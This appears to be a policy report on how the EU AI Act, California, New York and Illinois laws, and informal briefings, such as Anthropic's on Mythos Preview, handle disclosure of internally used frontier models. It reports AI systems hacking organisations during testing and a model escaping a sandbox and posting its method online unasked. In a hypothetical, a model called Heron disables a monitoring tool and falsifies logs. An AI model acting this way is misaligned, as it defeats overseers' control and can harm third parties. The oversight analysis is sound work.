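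Kwon and Casper argue that the Act covers most internal use. Under the Act, a company can "put into service" an AI system by supplying it for its "own use". Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff who use a model for real work usually connect it to code, tools and data, which makes it part of a system. Kwon and Casper read Article 2(8) as exempting work done before any deployment, internal or external. Article 2(6) exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research, but they think this does not extend to a model that speeds up commercial AI development.

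The Commission's guidelines partly support the wider reading. They treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Heron would probably meet this test if it wrote the code for the company's chatbot. It would be less certain to meet the test if it ran experiments for the next model, although the company might need those experiments to build its next product. If the company's staff and computers were all in California, it could also argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

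The wider reading is more convincing when staff use a model for daily work, because a model they depend on is no longer a prototype in any ordinary sense. The narrower reading fits a model still being tested. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle which reading is correct.

Another difficulty is that Article 52's early deadline can depend on what the developer intends. When the duty took effect in 2025, the Commission said it expected notices from developers planning to train large models "with a view to placing" them on the market. A developer with no such plan has a reason not to notify, and it can change its mind later. Officials have little chance of checking, and American state laws have the same circular problem.

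Kwon and Casper expect that, even if the Act covers internal use, the AI Office will receive mainly the framework and incident reports for a model that is never sold, because the Model Report is due when a model is placed on the market. This is in tension with their argument from Recital 97 that internal use can count as placement. If it can, Heron's Model Report was arguably due on 8 March, and the company would have had to update it after the April tests. The Commission could reduce the doubt by revising its guidelines.

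### The Commission's inquiries in 2026

Before August 2026, the AI Office could deal with developers only informally. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web said developers can be fined for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. Without these powers, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers, which could alert officials to models that developers have not declared.

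The first test came from two incidents that the companies themselves made public. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Foo reported on 31 July that the Commission was already talking to both companies (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

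By early September, the Commission had sent its first requests for information to selected developers, which it did not name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The following month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

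Because both incidents happened during testing, some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts them beyond the Act's reach. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The outcome may depend on which models the companies were testing. Under the guidelines, all versions a developer makes from one main training run count as the same model, and the developer must assess that model's risks throughout its life. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if the companies were testing versions of models they already sold.

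Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

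## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws that clearly cover models a developer uses only internally, while it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act does. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The state laws require a public report when a company releases a model and, normally every three months, a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. Unlike Article 52 of the EU's Act, they do not require notice of a planned training run.

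California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts to advise on policy. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish risk assessments of the models they use internally. Amendments replaced these public assessments with confidential summaries for the state's emergency office, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

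The other two states largely followed California's text. The final version of New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, aligned some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July. It was the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes.

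### What each law requires

The table compares the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
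| Models covered | Training compute above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same, if the company develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | Same as California |
| Companies with full duties ("large" developers) | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Public report | Before or at release | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
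| Confidential summary of internal risks | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to | Same as New York |
| Recipient of the summary | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York, with a copy to the attorney general |
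| Redactions in published documents | Allowed for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal compliance; the company must explain them as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years | Same | Same |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Incident, internal-risk and whistleblower reports | Incident and internal-risk reports | Same as California, plus unredacted audits and auditors' papers |
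| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |

Much of the public report is basic product information, such as the languages a model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. The report must include the release date but need not include how long staff had been using the model before then.

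The laws define *catastrophic risk* narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade human control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes a model that could put thousands of people out of work. As worded, it also excludes a model that carries out a cyberattack while an employee guides it step by step.

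Large developers must also publish a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how they set capability thresholds, protect unreleased models from theft and manage the risks of internal use. A framework sets out procedures and does not have to mention any particular model. Each company writes its own framework, and a state can seek a penalty if the company does not follow it.

The confidential summary is the only regular report that covers unreleased models, and the laws set very few requirements for its contents. A company must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not have to list its models, give test scores or describe what staff use them for. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, although its own framework may require one.

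California's constitution requires legislators to justify limits on public access to official records, and they wrote that disclosing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York's exemption cites the wrong section of the act for the internal-risk reports, which appears to be a drafting error.

The duty to report incidents also has a high threshold. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a *critical safety incident* only if it leads to death or injury. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

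### Five months of internal use

Suppose the hypothetical model Heron belongs to a large developer with offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. Staff in all three cities start using it on 8 March 2027. As before, tests reveal its hacking ability on 5 April, but this time the company releases it on 9 August, five months after staff started using it. The company sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter.

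Suppose also that on 24 May, during ordinary work, Heron switches off a monitoring tool and falsifies the log to hide this. The company notices the same day and decides that the behaviour meets the definition of an incident.

| Week of internal use | What happens | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (8 March) | Staff start using Heron | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4 (31 March) | First summary falls due | All three states: a summary of any assessment of internal use so far | Nothing |
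| 5 (5 April) | Tests reveal the hacking ability | Nothing | Nothing |
| 12 (24 May) | Heron deceives its developer | New York and Illinois: an incident report by 27 May | Nothing |
| 14 (8 June) | California's incident deadline | California: the incident report | Nothing |
| 17 (30 June) | Second summary falls due | All three states: a summary that should cover the hacking ability | Nothing |
| 23 (9 August) | The company releases Heron | The public report | A summary of the risk assessments and their results |

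Officials wait 86 days to hear about the hacking ability, and the public waits 126. Officials could wait longer in California, where the company can set any reasonable reporting schedule. If it chose to report every six months, on 31 March and 30 September, the state would learn of the hacking ability from the public report. In New York and Illinois, the agency would have to agree to that schedule.

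A model can also move from internal use to a public announcement between two summaries. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview to 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. A developer whose summaries were due in mid-February and mid-May could have gone through the same six weeks without telling California anything.

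Once a state receives the June summary, it may want to warn power grid operators or hospitals. New York's law expressly allows its office to share these summaries with other government bodies. The equivalent clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not the summaries, and both states must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. A California emergency official could therefore learn that Heron can break into well-protected networks but be unsure whether the law allows them to tell the federal government.

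If the company never released Heron, the public report would never be due, but officials would still receive summaries. In this respect, the state laws do better than the EU's code of practice. The public might eventually learn something about the incident in May, because each state must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. California's and New York's reports would be due on 1 January 2028, and Illinois's a year later. New York and Illinois can add other information relevant to the safety of frontier models, which would let them describe unreleased models in general terms.

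Limited releases are harder to classify. The laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, but exclude access mainly for development or evaluation. If Heron's developer lent the model to a government laboratory for testing in May, the developer would not have to publish a report. It probably would if it gave Heron to ten electricity companies to find flaws in their own systems, since those companies would be using the model for real work.

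### What regulators cannot check

A developer's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper studied the California and New York laws before Illinois passed its own, and found that neither defines "extensive" use. The word could refer to how many months staff have used the model, how many of them use it, or how much the company relies on its output. Heron's developer could call the first two months an experiment and postpone the review until May.

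This gap is limited because "extensively" applies only to the review, while the duty to send summaries covers any internal use. A regulator could therefore expect a summary about Heron in March even if the company denied that its use was extensive. However, the laws do not define "internal use" either, so a company could argue that a researcher testing a model is not yet using it.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duty on what a model does. The duty could begin when a company relies on the model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. A simpler rule would apply the duty once the total computing power used to run the model passes a threshold. Regulators could check this more easily, but the rule might cover a harmless model that runs all day and exclude a dangerous one that staff use for an hour a week.

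Kwon and Casper's objection to the summaries is more serious, because regulators do not receive the test results, the test methods or the logs of the model's actions. If Heron's developer wrote that "cyber risks from internal use remain low with current safeguards", an official could not tell whether Heron had failed the hacking tests or had passed them and was closely guarded. They would keep the reports confidential but add the underlying data, set standards for an adequate assessment, and require officials to act when a report shows certain capabilities.

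Charnock and colleagues are less worried, because they think the requirement to publish frameworks leaves developers with only weak incentives to mislead regulators. The three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. But a summary can be vague without being false, and a state would need evidence from inside the company to prove that one is false.

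Employees could provide that evidence. California's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who used Heron every day would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois goes further by also protecting any employee who reports a violation in good faith. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

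From 2028, the Illinois audits will fill part of the gap. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial stake in the company, and it cannot tie payment to the findings. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which covers the duty to send internal-risk summaries. An outside auditor could therefore compare the June summary from Heron's developer with the April test results. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. But the auditor judges whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

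Some developers already allow outside checks voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first cross-company comparison of risks from internal deployment. None of the three laws requires developers to take part in another such comparison.

### Knowing whom to ask

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in establishing jurisdiction. To show that a law covers a company, a regulator needs to know how much computing power the company used, what its model can do or how staff use it. But the regulator has no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

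Their clearest example is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, the day SB 53 became law. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced systems would take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. The department could ask for a system's code, training data and weights, far more than any state receives. Its evaluators would look for scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) and loss of control, both of which could happen inside a company.

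The bill's main enforcement tool is a ban on deploying a system without complying. It defines deployment as releasing a system, or giving access to it, outside the developer's custody. If Heron never left the company, the ban would never apply. The developer would probably still have to take part in the programme, but the department would have to know about Heron before it could ask for anything. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill, and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it.

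They regard New York's registration duty as a partial remedy. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement giving its owners, addresses and contacts. New York will publish the names of registered companies and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. Illinois has since adopted almost the same system. Officials will know whom to contact, but developers do not have to name any models in the statement.

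Even as a list of companies, the register will mostly contain names that officials already know, because only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to register. Revenue is a poor test of which companies matter for finding unreleased models. A well-funded start-up that plans to sell nothing until it has built an extremely powerful model might have no revenue. It would not have to register, publish a framework or send summaries of internal risks, even if its model were more capable than Heron. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but the penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

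New York has the best chance of fixing this without a new law. Its office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency, and could use that power to ask registered developers for a confidential list of their internal models. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company or model is covered, the problem Kwon and Casper identified.

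Federal contracts could create another gap, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency that bought early access to Heron might be able to write terms that barred the developer from telling California about it.

### One report for several regimes

Because the laws specify so little of what a summary should contain, Delaney and colleagues wrote a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A developer could use it to write a single report that satisfies the California and New York laws and the EU's code of practice. Illinois passed its law later, but its wording is close enough to the others that the same report should work there too.

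The guide covers harm from a model that may misbehave on its own and from an insider who may misuse, steal or tamper with it. In both cases, the company reports on means, motive and opportunity. For harm by Heron itself, means would include its scores in AI research and software engineering. Motive would include the results of "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave, and a log of any misbehaviour in daily use. Opportunity would cover the systems Heron can reach and how closely the company monitors it.

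On insider risk, the company would explain how much more an employee could do with Heron than with any public model. It would also describe how it vets staff, how many people have each level of access and what security violations it has recorded. An official could then judge whether "low risk" meant a weak model or a strong model under good control. The statutory summary can leave out this distinction.

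Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report, including an argument that the use is safe, whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. New York would then learn of Heron's internal use in the first week instead of the fourth. The material on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since it could show a malicious employee where the defences are weak. The rest would be more suitable for a public summary. This seems better than the state laws' approach of keeping everything about internal risk confidential.

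The guide is meant to go beyond the legal minimum, so developers can ignore much of it. It also leaves out theft by outside hackers, unless they work with an insider, on the grounds that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one. But officials who had just learned what Heron can do would probably ask about outside theft first. Each large developer's published framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders, but only as general practice.

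### What companies have filed in California

After almost a year of SB 53, outsiders have very little evidence of how well the confidential reports work. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, from the state's emergency office (Cal OES), links to a portal for incident reports and internal-risk summaries but gives no figures for either. California's register of official reports, in its entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report on incidents as due on 1 January 2027 and none as filed.

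That report has to cover only incidents, and SB 53 does not require the state to publish even the number of internal-risk summaries it has received. The public therefore cannot tell whether every large developer has sent them, which schedules the companies chose, or whether officials have ever questioned a summary. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could publish redacted versions at little extra cost, an idea related to proposals for fuller federal reports.

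More evidence is available about the law's public duties. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had raised cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. An outside group could make this challenge because OpenAI had released the model and had to publish its framework, but it could not easily have done so for a model that only staff used.

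OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the July break-in at Hugging Face if nobody was hurt and its models had not deceived the company in the way the law describes. Mission Local reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation and that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the state's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Constitutional challenges to disclosure laws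 may limit how much any new rules can require companies to publish.

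## Private briefings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview

Anthropic privately briefed US government officials on Claude Mythos Preview before announcing the model on 7 April 2026, though no federal rule required it to. The unreleased model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Informal briefings like these need no new law and can happen within days, but the company decides who attends, what they hear and when. OpenAI had already held briefings on similar terms.

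### OpenAI's earlier previews

In 2024, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Shows 'Strawberry' AI to the Feds* that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's team had demonstrated an unreleased technology called Strawberry to US national security officials that summer. Strawberry was meant to solve complex problems, such as those in mathematics, that chatbots of the time struggled with. The report relied on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the meetings, so the demonstration is plausible but unconfirmed.

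The evidence for a second briefing is stronger. On 19 January 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* (2025) reported that Altman would hold a closed-door briefing for officials in Washington on 30 January. OpenAI had announced the meeting when it released a set of economic proposals, according to The Decoder. Relying on a later Axios report, Kyrylenko (2025) writes in *The AI Deep State?* that Altman gave government leaders and policy experts an off-the-record demonstration of an AI agent that OpenAI planned to release by the end of March. The briefing also promoted AI's economic potential.

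### A month of internal use, then a leak

Before staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage the company's own systems. This was its first such review of a model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Over the following weeks, testers used the model to find critical bugs that normally only the world's best hackers could find. Company leaders began to worry about national security, according to a Bloomberg article published in the Miami Herald as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*.

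The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March. In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable. Anthropic's publishing software made uploads public by default, and the company blamed human error. In a draft announcement of Mythos among the files, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that a wave of similar models would outpace defenders. After Fortune contacted Anthropic, the company closed off the files and confirmed that a small group of early-access customers was already testing the model.

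### When officials heard

Three days after the leak, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. A company spokesperson later said Anthropic had briefed senior officials on the model's full offensive and defensive capabilities "prior to any external release", according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. An unnamed Anthropic official told Bloomberg that the talks included staff at CAISI and at CISA, the federal cyber defence agency. In mid-April, Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly confirmed the briefings.

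None of these accounts gives the date of the first briefing. On 10 April, Fortune (2026) wrote that, according to Axios, the warnings had begun at least a month earlier, but the Axios article was only 12 days old and did not give a start date.

It is also unclear what the spokesperson meant by "external release". Anthropic said in its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks. If the term included that early testing, the government must have heard about the model well before the leak. If it meant the April launch, some partners may have learned what the model could do before the government did.

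Senior officials were discussing the risk before the launch. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) cited a CNBC report that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies a week earlier. The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) described what appears to be the same call. It reported that a White House briefing had helped to alarm Vance beforehand, but did not identify who gave it.

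### What Anthropic published on 7 April

Along with the announcement, Anthropic published the system card and a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The post reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Hired experts checked 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

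The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model. The first three results come from Anthropic and the last from the UK's AI Security Institute, as The Decoder reported.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: share of 1,507 known flaws found from a description, with one attempt each | 83% | 67% |
| Working attacks developed from flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser | 181 | 2, in several hundred attempts |
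| Fully patched programs over which the model gained complete control, in a test of about 1,000 open-source projects | 10 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack | 22 | 16 |

The Firefox result is the most striking, but Anthropic had removed some of the browser's main defences for the test. Nearly every successful attack used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developer had already fixed in a newer version.

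The British test is a more realistic measure of an attack from start to finish. Human experts would need about 20 hours for it, and Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. But the institute found that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Anthropic also reported in its system card that, in tests by outsiders, the model failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

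Most of the flaws were still secret, because software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published *cryptographic hashes* of documents describing some of the flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different code. When Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can check that its hash matches the one from April, which confirms that the company already had the document then. Anthropic promised to publish each document once the flaw's disclosure process was complete, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

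### Project Glasswing and the later briefings

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview generally, although its safety policy did not require withholding it. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

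By June, the initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations. In October, it moved the project's members into a wider access programme for qualifying security professionals.

Private briefings continued after the launch. Anthropic briefed federal agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. The House Homeland Security Committee had a briefing in mid-May.

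| Date in 2026 | Days since internal use began | Who learned of the model or gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Anthropic's staff start using it |
| By 26 March | 30 | Early-access customers are testing it; the public learns of it from the leak |
| By 29 March | 33 | Some senior federal officials have received private warnings |
| 7 April | 42 | The public can read detailed test results; about 50 organisations have access |
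| 7–8 May | 72–73 | Federal chief information officers attend briefings |
| Mid-May | About 80 | A House committee receives a briefing |
| 2 June | 98 | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations |

### Briefing a government it was suing

Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon for most of this period. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", including autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei refused. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label previously used for companies associated with foreign adversaries, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits in early March, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. President Trump also ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. The company won a court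 order against that ban later in March, but it still could not take Pentagon contracts in April.

Officials still listened to Anthropic despite the dispute, but it affected how some of them interpreted the company's warnings. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, one administration official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models. Another accused the company of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". According to PBS, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also wondered whether the warnings were a tactic but urged people to take them seriously.

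The suspicion was reasonable, because Anthropic did benefit from its warning. Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on 17 April, and the Wall Street Journal reported that talks about Mythos had brought the two sides together to try to settle their feud. The British test results still suggest that the warning was largely accurate.

### The case that the briefings worked

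The strongest evidence in favour of the private briefings is that senior officials knew about the danger before the launch. Vance and Bessent were questioning technology companies a week beforehand. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* reported that Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of large banks on launch day. The Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised the combination of withholding the model, publishing a system card, briefing the government and working with companies on repairs.

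A legal duty to disclose might have served federal officials less well than private briefings. Under the EU's and California's rules, those officials might have received nothing before the launch, whereas Anthropic could call the relevant White House officials without waiting for a reporting date.

The briefings also seem to have been frank, but they are only weak evidence that companies tell officials more in private. The leaked draft, which Anthropic was preparing to publish, was about as blunt as the private warnings Axios described. The company may have told officials more about particular unpatched flaws, where secrecy would have been valuable, but whether it did is unclear from the public accounts.

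The repairs are harder to credit to the briefings. Glasswing's partners found the 10,000 flaws because they had the model, and they could have done so without the briefings. The government contributed by pushing banks and others to take the problem seriously, which probably helped, but the effect is difficult to measure.

### What informal briefing left to the company

Anthropic had an incentive to warn people quickly. According to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), Clark said on 13 April that Mythos was "not a special model" and that other companies would have similar systems within a few months. By early May, OpenAI had previewed a model with similar capabilities, according to the Wall Street Journal. The federal chief information officers therefore had their briefing just as Anthropic was ceasing to be the only company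 with this capability, although anyone could have read the system card in April.

Vance was worried about small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, yet Glasswing's first group of partners did not include the healthcare, water or power industries. They joined in June, partly because government officials had asked Anthropic to hold off on expanding access. Two weeks after the launch, CISA had received a briefing but had no access to the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

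Fortune reported that some security experts and open-source developers wanted Anthropic to release Mythos so that every defender could use it. Anthropic was probably right to refuse, because a release would have given attackers access too, and more than 99% of the known flaws were unpatched. But a private company made that decision, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that society was relying on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public".

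Officials could not be sure what a briefing had left out, either. In the system card, Anthropic disclosed that testers had asked an earlier version of the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. An official preparing for cyberattacks would want to know this, but no public record shows whether anyone in government heard about it before 7 April. Government bodies were among the outside testers, so some officials could check the company's claims about the model's abilities, but their tests would not necessarily have revealed an incident inside Anthropic.

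Anthropic could have created a written record with very little effort by sending a dated summary to a named office after each meeting. The summaries would show who knew what and when. If the contents had to stay secret, Anthropic could have published a hash of each summary, as it did for the software flaws. Congress could then have checked whether officials heard before customers did, and the company would have had evidence against the charge that it exaggerated the danger in private.

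Political relations are a harder problem. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the federal government usually coordinates between technology companies and utilities, but in April it was fighting Anthropic. It had also spent a year cutting CISA, the agency that would have led the coordination. Better disclosure would not have restored CISA's staff, but it might have helped with the dispute, since officials can more easily accept a legally required report than a favour from a company they are facing in court.

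OpenAI took a similar approach that spring. On 21 April, it demonstrated its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to about 50 federal cyber defence staff, a week after making it available to vetted users, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Officials who wanted access had to pass the same checks as commercial customers. OpenAI also consulted the administration before previewing its next cyber model. Both companies were limiting access to these models and had reason to explain why to officials. Anthropic had also campaigned for federal safety rules more than its rivals. A developer that opposed such rules, or that planned to keep a model only for its own research, would have much less reason to brief officials.

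## How Mythos changed US policy within three months

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework for AI legislation that would have left American companies largely free of regulation, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. Three months later, the administration had forced two Anthropic models offline and was vetting the first customers for a new OpenAI model. The change began with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using for 24 days when the framework came out.

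A new AI capability can catch officials unprepared because the developer doesn't tell them about it, tells them too late to act, or tells them in time but they have no plan. A legal duty to report would address the first problem, and an earlier deadline would address the second. Neither would do much about the third, which was the main problem in Washington between April and June.

### Bank chiefs and foreign regulators

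On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models, and to protect their systems. Regulators consider all the invited banks important to financial stability. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the real concern was these risks and not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

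The short notice for the meeting probably did the largest banks little harm. A source told Reuters, in a report carried by RTÉ, that Anthropic had briefed important people in industry before the launch. Within about a week, Morgan Stanley and BNY were among the banks testing Mythos. Small banks with no invitation to the meeting and no access to the model were in a much weaker position.

On 10 April, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks the same day, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

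A week later, finance ministers and central bankers came to Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Mythos dominated the conversation, although most attendees had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that global regulators would need to assess the threat quickly. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she did not think there was a governance framework for such models.

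Some European regulators complained that they had not been told enough about Mythos, because most of them could not test it. Anthropic's public system card gave them notice and some results, but without access to the model they could not judge how much danger it posed to European banks. One senior European banker said it was "too early to know" whether the company's warnings were true. Britain was better able to judge the danger, since UK AISI had tested the model.

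### An order signed at the second attempt

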